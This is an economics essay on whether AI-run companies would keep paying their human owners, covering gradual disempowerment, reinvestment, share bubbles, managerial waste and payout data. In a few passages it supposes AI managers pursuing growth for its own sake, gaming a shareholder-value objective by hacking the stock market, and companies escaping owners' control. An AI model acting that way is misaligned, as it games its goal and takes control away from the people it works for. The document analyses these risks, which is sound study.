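In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made a broader version of the argument. They think the economy serves people reasonably well today because it needs them. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the American economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of its income has gone to labour. If AI systems do the work, money will no longer go mainly to workers, and people will have less influence over what companies produce.

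Like Critch, they expect competition to make companies hand over decisions to AI. A company that kept strict human oversight of its investments and suppliers would be at a disadvantage and might be unable to compete. They add, citing Alexander, that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep a lot of wealth and may become richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks until almost all activity serves AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on.

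The two outcomes can look alike at first. Suppose an economy produces $100 and all of it goes to people. It then grows to $100,000, and people get 1 percent, or $1,000. They have ten times as much money but a much smaller share of the economy, which is relative disempowerment. But if AI-run companies have bid up the price of land and energy fiftyfold, people can buy only a fifth as much of these as before. They could then be short of food or housing in a very rich economy. People who own land would be much better off, since they could rent or sell it at the higher price.

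Income from capital therefore strongly affects which outcome people face, but Kulveit and colleagues say little about it. In their discussion of the economy, they mention capital ownership once as a way for people to benefit from growth without working, alongside government redistribution and a universal basic income. They don't ask whether AI-run companies would pay dividends, or who would buy shares in companies that didn't.

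A common reply is that everyone could own index funds, which hold small stakes in many companies, and that governments could tax AI. Defenders answer that such an economy might be hard to index. Even a perfect index fund would have nothing to pass on if none of its companies paid anything out.

### Whether anyone would automate consumption

Another reply is that nobody has a reason to remove people as the final owners and consumers. *The Autofac Era*, a blog post, forecasts a period in which AI does most work but has no motives of its own, so it would have no reason to run without people who want things. A company might need only one to three people to direct it, but people would still own companies and consume what they made. The post also forecasts a basic income for everyone, which governments would fund by investing in private companies.

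In the comments, a reader raised Alexander's battery company as an objection. The reply was that a company that automated consumption would remove the reason for doing anything else, and that parts of an economy that served only themselves have, in the past, been bubbles that collapsed. The exchange did not settle whether a bubble could last if it took in the entire economy.

The comparison with a bubble isn't very convincing. A bubble bursts when buyers stop believing that someone will pay them more later. The steel and robot companies don't depend on such a belief, because each uses what the other makes.

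Two other commenters questioned whether the economy needs ordinary consumers. One argued that a desire to expand and to win arms races would create enough demand, and that whoever controlled the machines would rather spend an extra dollar on expansion or weapons than on feeding people who produce little. The other pointed out that when the rich keep their money, factories keep running but make palaces and rockets instead of cars and houses, and whatever the rich save is invested. This seems right, and it means companies could do without most people as customers. The reply about consumption still applies to owners, though, because a person who controls an automated company has no obvious reason to set it up so that she never gets anything from it.

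### Three claims about reinvestment

The writers who worry about endless reinvestment make three claims that could be true or false separately.

| Claim | Who argues for it | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI managers would pursue growth for its own sake | Alexander, as a possible accident; Critch in his story, though he later put more weight on failed bargaining | Christiano, for any AI system that works for its owners |
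| Competition would force companies to reinvest everything | Critch | Christiano, who thinks the pressure is far too weak |
| Owners would lose the power to collect | Alexander, Critch and Kulveit and colleagues | Shulman, who expects governments to keep control of companies |

An AI manager might pursue growth because it was given a poor description of what owners want. Alexander suggested that a company told to maximize shareholder value might do so without keeping its shareholders alive. It might even hack the stock market and set its share price to infinity, which would give owners the largest possible gain on paper but no money. A participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that raising the share price isn't the same as benefiting shareholders. If this were the only problem, owners could replace the AI with a better one, as a bidder replaces managers who have let a company grow too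 fast.

If competition is the problem, replacing the AI system won't help, because the new one will face the same rivals. Owners would need an agreement or a law that bound all the companies. Kulveit and colleagues make a weaker claim than Critch. They argue that competition makes companies hand over decisions to AI, but that alone doesn't stop a company from paying dividends.

Owners could also lose the power to collect profits even if their AI systems served them faithfully at first. Kulveit and colleagues expect markets to become too fast and complicated for people to take part in, and they expect companies to use their wealth to influence governments. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing service that runs on borrowed computers and takes payment in bitcoin. The government could arrest the programmer, but it couldn't close the company without arresting every driver and passenger. The programmer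 still receives a little of the profit because she wrote that payment into the code. An owner who can enforce such a payment can accept an AI manager that favours growth, though competition may make the payment expensive.

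## Whether owners can live on shares that never pay

An owner who can't make a company pay her can still try to sell her shares. But if everyone knows the company will never pay anybody, a buyer gets only the chance to resell them. Could owners live on such sales forever?

### The price of a share that never pays

Suppose an investor buys a share, collects its payouts for T years and then sells it. If she requires a return of r a year, the most she will pay is:

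**Price today = present value of the payouts up to year T + (price in year T) / (1 + r)ᵀ**

For an ordinary share, the last term hardly matters once T is large. If a share pays $10 a year forever and investors require a 10 percent annual return, it sells for $100. The price in year fifty accounts for only 85 cents of that, and the payouts up to then account for the rest.

If a share never pays out, today's price depends entirely on the price at which an owner can later sell it. The share's price has to rise each year by r, the return she requires. At 10 percent, a share that costs $1 today has to sell for about $117 in fifty years and about $13,800 in a hundred.

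Economists define a share's fundamental value as the present value of everything it will pay, and call any price above that a bubble. A share that never pays has a fundamental value of zero, so its whole price is a bubble. Most real companies that pay nothing now are different, because investors expect that they or an acquirer will pay some day.

### Why a fixed group of owners can't live on a bubble

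Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, asked whether sensible traders would ever pay a bubble price. One of his examples has two traders and a share that pays $1 a year. The traders are so impatient that they value a dollar next year at 50 cents today, so the share's fundamental value is 50 cents plus 25 cents plus 12.5 cents and so on, or $1. Suppose the share instead sells for $2, then for $3, $5 and $9 in the following years. A year after paying $2, a buyer collects the $1 dividend and sells the share for $3. That $4 is worth $2 at the time of purchase, so the price seems fair, as does the price in every later year.

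Trader A sells the share to trader B for $2, B sells it back for $3, and they keep trading. But A can keep his $2 and never buy again. B can sell once for $3 and stop, which leaves him no worse off than if he had never traded. If both plan to stop this way, they expect to gain a total of $2 from a share whose payouts are worth only $1. Their plans can't both work, because each trader needs the other to still be buying when he stops.

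In Tirole's model, a fixed number of traders hold and trade a share, and their combined gains must equal the value of its payouts. He proved that no bubble can exist if all of them plan ahead properly, even if some know more than others. He assumed that their beliefs differ only because their information does, and he accepted that joining a bubble may be profitable if a trader can find a "sucker".

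If a company never pays its owners, their gains add up to zero. One owner can live well by selling shares, but that money comes from later owners.

### When young people keep buying

The argument fails if new buyers keep arriving. *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* (Tirole, 1985) models an economy in which people work when they are young, save part of their wages and live on their savings when they are old. If the old own shares that never pay, the young will buy them if they expect to resell them to the next generation at a price that matches the return on machines. Each generation can then live on what the next one pays, and this can continue indefinitely.

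Owners can sometimes live on shares that never pay, provided the price doesn't outgrow the buyers' savings. Suppose buyers have $1,000 of savings each year, that this amount grows by 3 percent a year, and that all the never-paying shares sell for $100 in total. If investors require a 10 percent return, the price must rise 10 percent a year, and in year 36 the shares will cost more than everything the buyers have. Buyers in year 35 will realize this and refuse to buy. Buyers in year 34 will expect that refusal and refuse too, and the same reasoning works back to the present, so the price should be zero today. If investors required only 2 percent, the shares would take up a smaller part of savings every year and the bubble could last.

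Tirole's condition compares the economy's growth rate with the return investment would earn without a bubble. If the return is higher than growth, no bubble can exist. If it is positive but lower than growth, a bubble can have any size up to some maximum. Only the largest possible bubble keeps pace with the economy, and any smaller one shrinks to a negligible share of it. Tirole also claimed that a bubble must exist in some circumstances. Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on ‘Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations’*, showed that this claim is wrong as he stated it and needs extra conditions.

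An economy that grows at 3 percent while investments earn 10 percent is far from meeting the condition. Faster growth from AI wouldn't necessarily help, because machines productive enough to make an economy grow by 20 percent a year would probably also earn their owners a much higher return.

Land makes a bubble even less likely. If rents grew as fast as the economy and investors required a return below the growth rate, land would be infinitely valuable, so the required return normally has to be above growth. Hirano and Toda (2026), in *Land, G versus R, and Infinite Debt Rollover*, found exceptions when some parts of the economy grow faster than others. Land itself can then have a bubble, and borrowers can repay old debts with new ones for ever, which makes their debt much like a share that never pays.

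Even where a bubble is possible, an owner can't count on it staying in her shares. In one of Tirole's examples, the total bubble follows a steady path but moves at random between shares and gold, so someone who owns only shares could lose her part of it. He also pointed out that a bubble in share prices gives people a strong incentive to start new companies. If investors will buy shares that never pay out, founders can issue as many as they like.

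Tirole's model has a more serious problem if AI systems do nearly all the work. The young people in the model buy shares with their wages, and in such an economy they might have no wages to save. They could inherit shares from their parents, but only shares that the parents had not sold to live on.

A bubble also absorbs savings that could have paid for machines. In Tirole's model this can be useful, because bubbles arise only when there are so many machines that their return is below the economy's growth rate. *Asset Bubbles and Endogenous Growth* models growth as coming from improvements in workers' productivity that depend on people's choices. In that model, a bubble slows growth and harms everyone born after it appears.

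### A company that always has a reason to wait

Few people would knowingly buy shares in a company that was certain never to pay its shareholders. But they could end up owning such shares if the company kept finding good reasons to delay payment.

As before, if a company's $100 of assets earn the 10 percent a year that its owners require, it is worth $100 today however late it pays out, and nothing if it never does. Now suppose the assets earn 12 percent:

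| When the company pays out everything | Amount it pays | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 | $100 |
| In 10 years | $311 | $120 |
| In 50 years | $28,900 | $246 |
| In 100 years | about $8.4 million | $606 |
| In 200 years | about $698 billion | about $3,670 |
| Never | $0 | $0 |

Each year the company delays a payout adds about 1.8 percent to the payout's present value, so there is no best date to pay. If the board asks every January whether the owners would do better by waiting another year, the correct answer is always yes, but if the board acts on that answer every year, the owners get nothing.

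The company can escape this by paying a little along the way. If it pays out 3 percent of its assets each year and reinvests the other 9 percent it earns, its payouts grow by 9 percent a year. By the formula used earlier for Marris's model, the shares are worth 3 / (0.10 − 0.09) = $300. If it pays out 2.5 percent, they are worth $500. If it pays out 2 percent or less, but more than zero, the payouts grow at least as fast as the owners discount them, so their total value has no limit. This company therefore has excellent reasons to reinvest almost all its earnings, but no reason to withhold payouts for ever.

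An unlimited value is also a sign that the assumptions can't hold forever. A company would eventually run out of projects that earn 12 percent, or investors would stop accepting 10 percent elsewhere.

A small risk of losing everything is enough to reverse the advice to wait. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that war, theft or a change in the law will wipe out the owners' claim. Waiting a year then multiplies the value of the payout by 1.12 × 0.98 / 1.10, or about 0.998, so the owners do slightly better if the company pays now.

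Economists ran into the same problem when they asked how much a whole country should save. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), thought it wrong to give future people's enjoyment less weight than our own. But adding up enjoyment over endless time can give infinity for good and bad plans alike. Ramsey avoided this by assuming that people's enjoyment has a maximum level, which he called Bliss, and looking for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it.

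In *The Existence of an Optimum Savings Program* (1962), Sukhamoy Chakravarty questioned whether problems of this kind have a best plan. Tjalling Koopmans gave a fuller answer in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965). In his model, a best plan exists if people discount the future or treat all generations alike. None exists if later generations count for more, because putting off some consumption a little longer is then always better, as it is for the company that earns 12 percent.

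In these models, an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, so someone who will be hundreds of times richer in fifty years would probably want to spend some of the money now. An AI system that maximizes a company's present value at a fixed discount rate of 10 percent ignores this, so it could keep recommending that the company delay payouts long after the owners would have wanted the money.

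Economists often rule out endless delay by requiring the present value of what people leave unspent to shrink towards zero. The company that earns 10 percent and never pays out fails this test, because the present value of its assets is $100 in every future year. That $100 is the amount its owners have lost.

### Who buys when many owners sell

Suppose instead that investors do expect payouts eventually, so the shares have value. Owners who want to spend before then still have to find buyers with money. The Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor modeled this in *Marginal Productivity and the Macro-Economic Theories of Distribution* (1966). In his model, companies keep part of their profits, which raises the value of their shares. Shareholders sell some shares and spend the proceeds, and workers buy shares with savings from their wages, mostly through pension funds and insurers.

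If companies sell no new shares, the two sides have to match:

**Workers' saving = shareholders' spending out of share gains**

If companies do sell new shares, workers' saving has to pay for those too, which leaves less to buy shares from existing shareholders. When shareholders try to sell more than savers want to buy, share prices rise by less, so shareholders gain less and spend less.

In this version, companies pay no dividends. They take in $900 a year after all costs except wages, pay wages from that and invest the rest. Workers save a tenth of their wages, and shareholders want to spend half of any rise in the value of their shares.

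| Wages | Profit that companies keep | Workers' saving | Rise in share values | Shareholders' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $200 | $70 | $140 | $70 |
| $350 | $550 | $35 | $70 | $35 |
| $0 | $900 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As wages fall, companies keep more profit and shareholders can spend less of it. In the last row, the companies invest $900 a year and their owners can't spend any of it. The assumption that shareholders always want to spend half is crude. If they wanted to spend nothing, the shares could have a high price even without wages, but only as long as nobody tried to live on them.

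In every row, workers and shareholders together spend what companies pay in wages. In the first row, workers spend $630 and shareholders spend $70. Share sales change who spends the money but don't add to the total. In a real economy people also receive interest, rent and money from the government, so even without wages or payouts they could still live on government money raised by taxing companies, or on rent from land they own.

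The result changes if companies buy the shares. Suppose that, in the economy without wages, companies spend $90 of their $900 on buying one another's shares from people. The sellers now have $90 of corporate profits to spend. This is in effect a payout, and net payout as defined earlier already includes it when one company takes over another for cash. People could therefore live on share sales even if no company ever paid a dividend or bought back its own stock.

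When one company buys another, the money comes out of company profits, as with other payouts, only if the buyer doesn't pay with new shares or borrowed cash. Managers who want growth might pay in cash anyway. Mobil, one of the oil companies Jensen discusses, expanded by buying Marcor from its shareholders. An AI-run firm could pay people a lot of money if it grew by buying other companies, but not if it grew only by using robots to build more robots and mines.

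People as a group would still own everything indirectly, but these purchases can take away their control. When a company buys shares from a person, its managers usually get the votes attached to those shares, which may make it harder for the remaining human owners to demand a payout later.

### Whether people spend gains they haven't received

In Kaldor's model, shareholders spend a fixed fraction of their gains. Real shareholders may treat a higher share price quite differently from cash, although under the 1961 theorem they have no reason to.

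Baker, Nagel and Wurgler (2007), in *The Effect of Dividends on Consumption*, tested this on two sets of American households. One came from a government survey of household spending between 1988 and 2001, with 3,106 yearly observations of households that had money in the stock market. They compared households with similar incomes, wealth and total investment returns but different dividends. An extra dollar of dividends went with about 75 cents of extra spending over the year, while an extra dollar of gains went with no measurable change. When they looked at how each household's spending changed as its dividends changed, the dividend estimate fell to somewhat under 40 cents.

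The other set came from a large discount broker's records for 1991 to 1996, which showed how much money customers took out of their accounts, but not what they did with it. On average, customers withdrew 35 cents of each dollar of dividends in the month they received it, or 77 cents if the dividend wasn't unusually large. They withdrew about 2 cents of each dollar of total return. Baker and colleagues found that customers mostly didn't put the dividend money back within a year.

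The low figure for gains could reflect planning ahead. Someone who spreads a gain over the rest of her life may spend only a few cents of each dollar in the first year. Baker and colleagues were more surprised by the high spending from dividends. They also noted that gains vary about thirty times as much as dividends, so gains could still explain roughly as much of the variation in withdrawals as dividends do.

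Baker and colleagues thought the best explanation for the pattern was mental accounting, in which people treat dividends as income they may spend and share gains as capital they should leave alone. People who intend to spend money may choose shares that pay dividends, but that doesn't easily explain why customers withdrew small special dividends, which companies pay irregularly and without much warning, at about the same rate as ordinary ones. Trading costs don't explain the pattern well either, because customers who traded often could have reinvested their dividends at almost no extra cost, yet they withdrew at least as much as the others. Nor does the need to pay tax, since highly taxed customers withdrew nearly all of their smaller dividends, far more than they needed for the tax.

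In a comment published with the paper, James Poterba warned that the survey missed the richest households, who own most of the shares. More than half of the dividends on American tax returns for 2004 went to taxpayers with incomes above $200,000, about 2 percent of all taxpayers. Nobody in the survey sample earned much more than $300,000. Households also estimated the value of their shares only roughly, and such errors make spending from gains look smaller than it is.

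Swedish data cover more of the wealth distribution. In *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi (2020) used data on households' actual shareholdings. Households may change their investments before a big purchase, so to separate cause from effect, they predicted each household's gains and dividends from the shares it had held earlier. The poorer half of households spent 23 cents of each dollar of unrealized gains, and the richest 30 percent spent about 3 cents. Rich and poor households both spent a larger share of their dividends than of their gains. Müller-Dethard, Reinhardt and Weber (2023) compared such studies in *Reinvesting Dividends* and put the Swedish households' spending from dividends at 40 to 60 percent within a year.

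For the economy as a whole, the 3-cent figure probably matters most, because rich households own most shares. If companies kept $100 that they would otherwise have paid these households, and share prices rose by the full $100, the households would spend about $3 more in the first year. They could sell shares to spend more, but people with plenty of other money have little need to.

German investors also time their spending to dividends. Bräuer, Hackethal and Hanspal (2022), in *Consuming Dividends*, matched bank customers' spending with their investments and survey answers. Customers of all ages, incomes and wealth levels spent more around the days their dividends arrived, and they spent about 14 percent of the money in the first week. Bräuer and colleagues concluded that neither a shortage of money nor impulsiveness explained this well. If these investors plan their spending around dividends,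 some of them might plan around share sales instead if the dividends stopped.

In *Reinvesting Dividends*, Müller-Dethard and his colleagues tracked dividends that other German investors received through an online broker between 2007 and 2011, following the payments for up to a year. The investors reinvested 79 percent of their dividends and withdrew almost nothing to spend. *Reinvesting or Consuming Dividends* attributes the difference from earlier studies to where the money arrives. Customers tend to spend dividends that arrive in the checking account they use for shopping, and to reinvest those that stay in a brokerage account. They usually reinvest in the easiest way, for example by selling fewer shares than they otherwise would.

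People at different banks treat the same kind of income so differently that a simple form of mental accounting is less convincing. The difference also suggests that habits could change if companies stopped paying dividends. A broker could sell 3 percent of each customer's shares every year and send the money to the customer's checking account, and many customers would probably spend it much as they now spend dividends. One broker could do this easily, but if every broker did it, buyers would need enough spare money to purchase all the shares being sold.

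## What managers have done with money they could keep

When an owner sells shares, the price depends partly on what buyers expect managers to do with retained profits. Jensen gave reasons to expect waste, and the oil industry of the early 1980s fitted his account well. Economists have since tried to measure how much other companies waste.

Many companies invest more when they have more cash, but this doesn't show that the extra investment is bad. A company often has more cash because its business is improving, in which case it should probably invest more. It may also have had good projects all along but no way to pay for them. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988) argued that outside investors find it hard to judge a company's projects, so raising outside money can cost a company much more than using its own profits. They found that investment followed cash flow more closely at companies that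 paid no dividends. They accepted that mature companies with well-known prospects may not have this problem.

Suppose a company can spend $10 on a project worth $10.50, and selling new shares costs it 8 percent of the amount raised. To get $10 it has to sell about $10.87 of shares, so the project isn't worth doing. If the company has kept $10 from an earlier year, it can do the project and its owners gain 50 cents. Companies also keep cash to get through bad years. To test for waste, researchers therefore have to find out whether the money went into good projects, which is much harder than finding out that the company spent it.

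### Companies that won lawsuits

Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, looked for companies that had received a lot of money without any change in their prospects. They searched newspaper indexes for lawsuits and found eleven American companies that had won or settled one. The disputes were over such things as broken contracts and products the company no longer made, so the outcome had little bearing on future business. After tax and legal fees, the median award was worth 22 percent of the company's assets.

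Most of these companies had poor prospects. Investors valued the median company at 52 cents for each dollar of assets in its accounts, a ratio known as Tobin's q. A ratio well below 1 suggests that further investment in the same business would be worth less than it cost. Managers acting in the owners' interest would have paid out most of the award or used it to repay debt.

| What the median company did after the award | Amount as a share of the award |
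|---|---|
| Extra investment in its existing operations | 6% |
| Acquisitions of other businesses | 101% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |
| Buybacks above their earlier level | 15% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Extra long-term debt | 15% |

(Each row is a separate median, so they don't add up to 100 percent.)

DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. It got rid of two of its three new businesses within two years. UNC Resources moved from uranium into pilot training and turbine repairs.

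The buyback money went mostly to large outside shareholders rather than to shareholders in general. Managers were using the company's money to remove the people best able to challenge them. Berkey Photo, for example, paid more than the market price to buy out its largest shareholder, which had been planning to raise its stake to 45 percent. Only Howell and Jamesbury paid out a large part of the award as dividends, and they were the companies where managers and their families owned a lot of the shares.

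To estimate the losses, Blanchard and colleagues compared each company's value after three years with what it would have been if the money spent on research, investment and acquisitions had earned 10 percent in an account. By one estimate, the median company was $31 million worse off, a large loss for a group whose median assets were about $63 million. Two other estimates, which made different assumptions about the value of the shares, gave median losses of about $20 million and almost nothing. Where the money went is therefore stronger evidence of waste than these totals.

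Three of the eleven companies made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with another company within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggested that managers who leave cash in the bank attract bidders who want to spend it themselves. If so, the fear of a takeover can encourage waste. Manne and Jensen expected the opposite, though they assumed that bidders would run the company better.

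Eleven troubled companies can't represent American business, and there was no comparison group of similar companies without awards. One of the eleven, Jamesbury, also fits the funding-constraint explanation quite well. It started building a plant for new products after its award, and its market value rose by more than the award, as if investors thought it could finally pay for a good project.

### Oil companies after prices collapsed

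Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, studied how 26 oil-dependent companies invested in their other businesses after the 1986 fall in oil prices reduced their income. Cheaper oil doesn't make an unrelated project worse, so a company that judged each project on its merits should have continued it. But the companies cut their non-oil investment compared with the typical company in the same industry. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985, which suggests that oil money had been supporting weak businesses.

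Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, doubted that these companies were short of money. Cash flow had risen at six of them. At DuPont it rose by more than $750 million, yet the company cut total investment by $309 million. The group's holdings of cash and securities grew by more than a quarter in 1986, to $31.5 billion, and more than half of the companies bought back shares. Schnure thought only one company was really constrained, apart from one that had defaulted on its debts.

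He also questioned whether the non-oil units had been investing too much in 1985. Only 5 of the 39 units (13 percent) had invested more than their pre-tax income, compared with 69 percent of other companies in the same industries.

Schnure makes a good case that most of these companies could have afforded to keep investing, but he doesn't explain why their non-oil units cut back more than competitors did. Shin and Stulz offer a possible reason. They found that investment by a diversified company's smallest division depended on how much cash the other divisions brought in, and they found no sign that companies gave more to divisions in industries with better opportunities. They attribute this to bureaucratic rigidity, meaning that each division's share of the budget changes slowly. If they are right, when the oil budget shrinks, the other budgets shrink too, even if the company has plenty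 of cash.

A rigid budget can cost the owners money even when no one is trying to build an empire. But none of this work measured what the projects earned, so we can't tell from it how much the owners lost.

### Buying other companies

Acquisitions are easier to judge, because investors react on the day a company announces one. Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, studied 487 of them from 1977 to 1993. Companies with a lot of cash were more likely to try to buy others, and to buy outside their own line of business. Their share prices also did worse, with cash-rich bidders losing about seven cents of value for each dollar they held beyond what they needed.

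That is a real cost, but it leaves 93 cents of the dollar. The 7-cent estimate may be too low, because investors seem to have underestimated the damage at first. Oler (2007) found in *Does acquirer cash level predict post-acquisition returns?* that buyers with more cash also had lower share returns after the acquisition, and their operating assets earned less.

As with the oil companies' purchases, some of what the bidder loses may go to the target's shareholders, so someone who owns shares in both companies may lose very little. But Harford found that operating performance fell after cash-rich companies made acquisitions, and that decline is a loss to owners as a group.

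Later researchers have disputed Harford's explanation. Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, found that buyers with more cash had lower returns only when they paid at least partly in shares. Managers who have plenty of cash but choose to pay in shares probably think the shares are overpriced, and investors mark the shares down when they realize this. If cash tempted managers into bad purchases, returns should also have been lower when cash-rich buyers paid entirely in cash, but they weren't. *Cash-rich Acquirers Do Not Make Bad Acquisitions* also disputes his result, and points out that cash gives a company flexibility and protects it against risks.

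It is fairly well established that companies with more cash buy more businesses, but researchers still dispute whether the cash makes them buy worse ones.

### Investing more than expected

Richardson (2006) tried to detect waste in all kinds of investment. He estimated how much each company would normally invest, given its growth prospects, past investment and other features, and counted anything above that as overinvestment. He found that overinvestment was concentrated in the companies with the most free cash flow, and that it was lower at some kinds of companies, including those with activist shareholders.

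This method can't measure total waste. Because the estimate comes from what companies do, overinvestment averages zero across the sample. If every company wasted a tenth of its budget, the waste would count as normal.

The estimate can also miss an improvement in a company's prospects. When that happens to a company that has discovered a product that brings in a lot of cash and is worth expanding, the company will appear to have both high free cash flow and too much investment, even though the expansion should benefit its owners. Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of overinvestment of free cash flow*, agreed that companies' investment seems to respond too strongly to their current cash flow, but he thought Richardson's method had conceptual and practical problems in identifying the reason.

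### What a retained dollar is worth to investors

A more direct measure of waste is how much the value of a company's shares rises when it holds an extra dollar of cash, because shareholders discount cash held by managers they don't trust.

Most researchers estimate this amount with Faulkender and Wang's 2006 method. For each company and year, they take the return on its shares and subtract the return on a group of companies of similar size and valuation. They then estimate how the difference varies with the change in the company's cash, allowing for changes in earnings, other assets, research spending, interest, dividends and borrowing. They divide the amounts by the company's market value at the start of the year, so the result is in dollars of share value per dollar of cash.

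Suppose two companies are each worth $100 in January and differ only in that one ends the year with $10 more cash. If its shares return 6 percentage points more, investors have valued the extra $10 at $6, or 60 cents on the dollar. Faulkender and Wang estimated that investors valued an extra dollar of cash at 94 cents in an average company.

A value of 60 cents means that an owner's shares rise by 60 cents when the company keeps a dollar that belongs to her. If the company paid her the dollar as a dividend and she owed 15 percent tax on it, she would have 85 cents, so she is worse off when the company keeps the dollar only if the value is below 85 cents. In *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*, Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2020) therefore expect a value of at most about 85 cents for a company with more cash than good projects, even if its managers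 are entirely loyal.

The value can also be above a dollar, because an extra dollar lets a company do more of the good projects it can't otherwise pay for. But the company could raise the money by selling new shares, which costs large companies about 6 to 8 percent of the amount raised. For a company that does this, the value shouldn't go much above $1.09.

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007) used the method to compare well and badly governed American companies between 1990 and 2003. They counted a company as badly governed if it had many takeover defences in one comparison, and if large institutional investors owned little of it in the other. The table shows their estimates of what a dollar of cash was worth, next to those Halford and colleagues got when they tried to reproduce them.

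| Type of company | Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith | Halford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Many takeover defences | $0.42 | $0.88 |
| Few takeover defences | $1.62 | $1.23 |
| Small stakes held by large institutions | $0.88 | $1.22 |
| Large stakes held by large institutions | $1.27 | $1.37 |

The widely known figure of 42 cents would mean that owners of companies with strong defences lost more than half of each extra dollar the companies kept. In the reproduction, the figure for the same companies is 88 cents. That is more than the 85 cents an owner would have kept from a dividend taxed at 15 percent, so the reproduction shows no clear sign of waste.

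The high values are also a problem. If a dollar in a well-governed company were worth $1.62, the company would be passing up projects that return as much as 62 percent because it couldn't raise the money. Even a company selling shares to the public for the first time pays only about 25 percent to raise money. Halford and colleagues got close to $1.62 only when they left extreme observations unadjusted, although Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith reported adjusting theirs.

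Halford and colleagues then checked whether the standard method values a dollar the same whether a company is gaining it or losing it, as it should. The method valued a dollar at $1.07 for an average company whose cash was rising and at 15 cents for one whose cash was falling. When they followed companies whose cash rose one year and fell the next (or the reverse), the estimate changed by a factor of about seven within a year. The estimates probably mix the value of cash with the effect of news about the company. If a company's cash rises because a product is selling well, its shares may go up because of the product rather than the cash.

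Halford and colleagues explain why we need the exact values, not only the difference between well and badly governed companies. If better governance raises the value from 60 to 70 cents, managers are probably wasting less, but if it raises the value from $1.20 to $1.30, the company may just have become shorter of money. We can't tell which has happened without a reliable figure for each company.

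*The Marginal Value of Cash* instead models how a company decides what to save when outside money is expensive and managers may have aims of their own, then fits the model to data. It also criticizes the older estimates as often implausibly high or low. Such a model can separate the two explanations, but its results depend on how well it describes real companies.

Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2006) compared countries and found that cash added much less to a company's value where the law protected investors poorly. This is consistent with what La Porta and his colleagues found about dividends, and the same caution about comparing countries applies.

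### The 1936 tax on retained profits

In March 1936 President Roosevelt asked Congress to tax the profits that companies kept. The law Congress passed that year added a tax of 7 to 27 percent on undistributed profits, with higher rates for companies that kept a larger share.

If companies had been keeping the right amount, such a tax should have made shareholders poorer, because it would push companies to pay out money they could have used well or charge them for keeping it. If managers had been keeping too much, the extra payouts might be worth more to shareholders than the tax cost them. Christie and Nanda (1994) found that share prices rose on average at news of the tax, which suggests that investors thought payouts had been too low.

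This is useful evidence because it covers many companies at once, and none of them chose the change. But it comes from a few days of trading, and the original proposal would also have abolished the ordinary corporate income tax, which could have raised share prices by itself. Critics said the new tax hurt small, growing companies that had no other source of money. Congress cut it sharply in 1938 and let it lapse at the end of 1939.

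### How much managers waste, and where

The losses appear to be largest where Jensen expected them, at companies with a lot of cash, few good projects and shareholders with little power to intervene. Some of the lawsuit winners spent more than their award on acquisitions, often in businesses they knew nothing about. For cash-rich buyers in general, Harford estimates the loss at seven cents per excess dollar of cash, though that figure is disputed. At ordinary large companies, the tests can't reliably distinguish the loss from zero.

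Some companies probably keep too much money while others have too little. An analysis of 560 American companies from 1977 to 1996 found that some behaved as if they were short of cash and others as if their managers had too much freedom. An average across all the companies would hide this difference, and forcing every company to pay out more would help owners in the second group but hurt owners in the first.

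Much of this evidence is also old. Chen and Chen (2012) found that an average American company put about 30 cents of each extra dollar of cash flow into investment in 1967 and almost nothing by 2006, though the link between cash flow and investment is still strong when investment is defined more broadly. DeAngelo and colleagues note that the group of companies supplying most payouts has changed since the 1980s. A rate of waste measured on bidders from 1977 to 1993 may not apply to the companies that hold most of the cash today.

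These studies also covered markets where investors could expect to be paid some day. Cash that investors are certain never to receive adds nothing to a share's value, so estimates anywhere near a dollar imply that investors expected most of these companies to pay it out eventually.

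## How much profit is paid out, by company age and by country

Investors in large American companies have had good reason to expect payouts. S&P 500 companies paid their shareholders $1.685 trillion in the twelve months to September 2025 (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2025). That was about 84 percent of their reported profit, and in some recent years they paid out more than they earned.

| Period | Reported profit | Dividends | Buybacks | Payouts as a share of profit |
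|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1,119 billion | $456 billion | $806 billion | 113% |
| 2020 | $784 billion | $483 billion | $520 billion | 128% |
| 2022 | $1,453 billion | $565 billion | $923 billion | 102% |
| 2024 | $1,771 billion | $630 billion | $943 billion | 89% |
| Year to September 2025 | $1,995 billion | $665 billion | $1,020 billion | 84% |

A company can pay out more than its profit by borrowing or by using cash it already has. The share of profit paid out has fallen since 2018 because profits rose by 78 percent and payouts by only 33 percent.

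*Equity Buybacks*, a note from the investment manager Neuberger, puts the same companies' buybacks at a record $1.10 trillion for the twelve months to June 2026. Share prices have risen faster than dividends. *Why Dividend and Capital Return Strategies Have Stood Out in 2026* (Watts, 2026) reports that a year's dividends came to 1.12 percent of the index's value in April 2026, the lowest in records that begin in 2002. At that rate, an owner with $100,000 in the index received about $1,120 a year in dividends.

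None of these totals subtracts the value of new shares that companies issue. When Fried and Wang subtracted it for an earlier decade, the total fell by nearly half.

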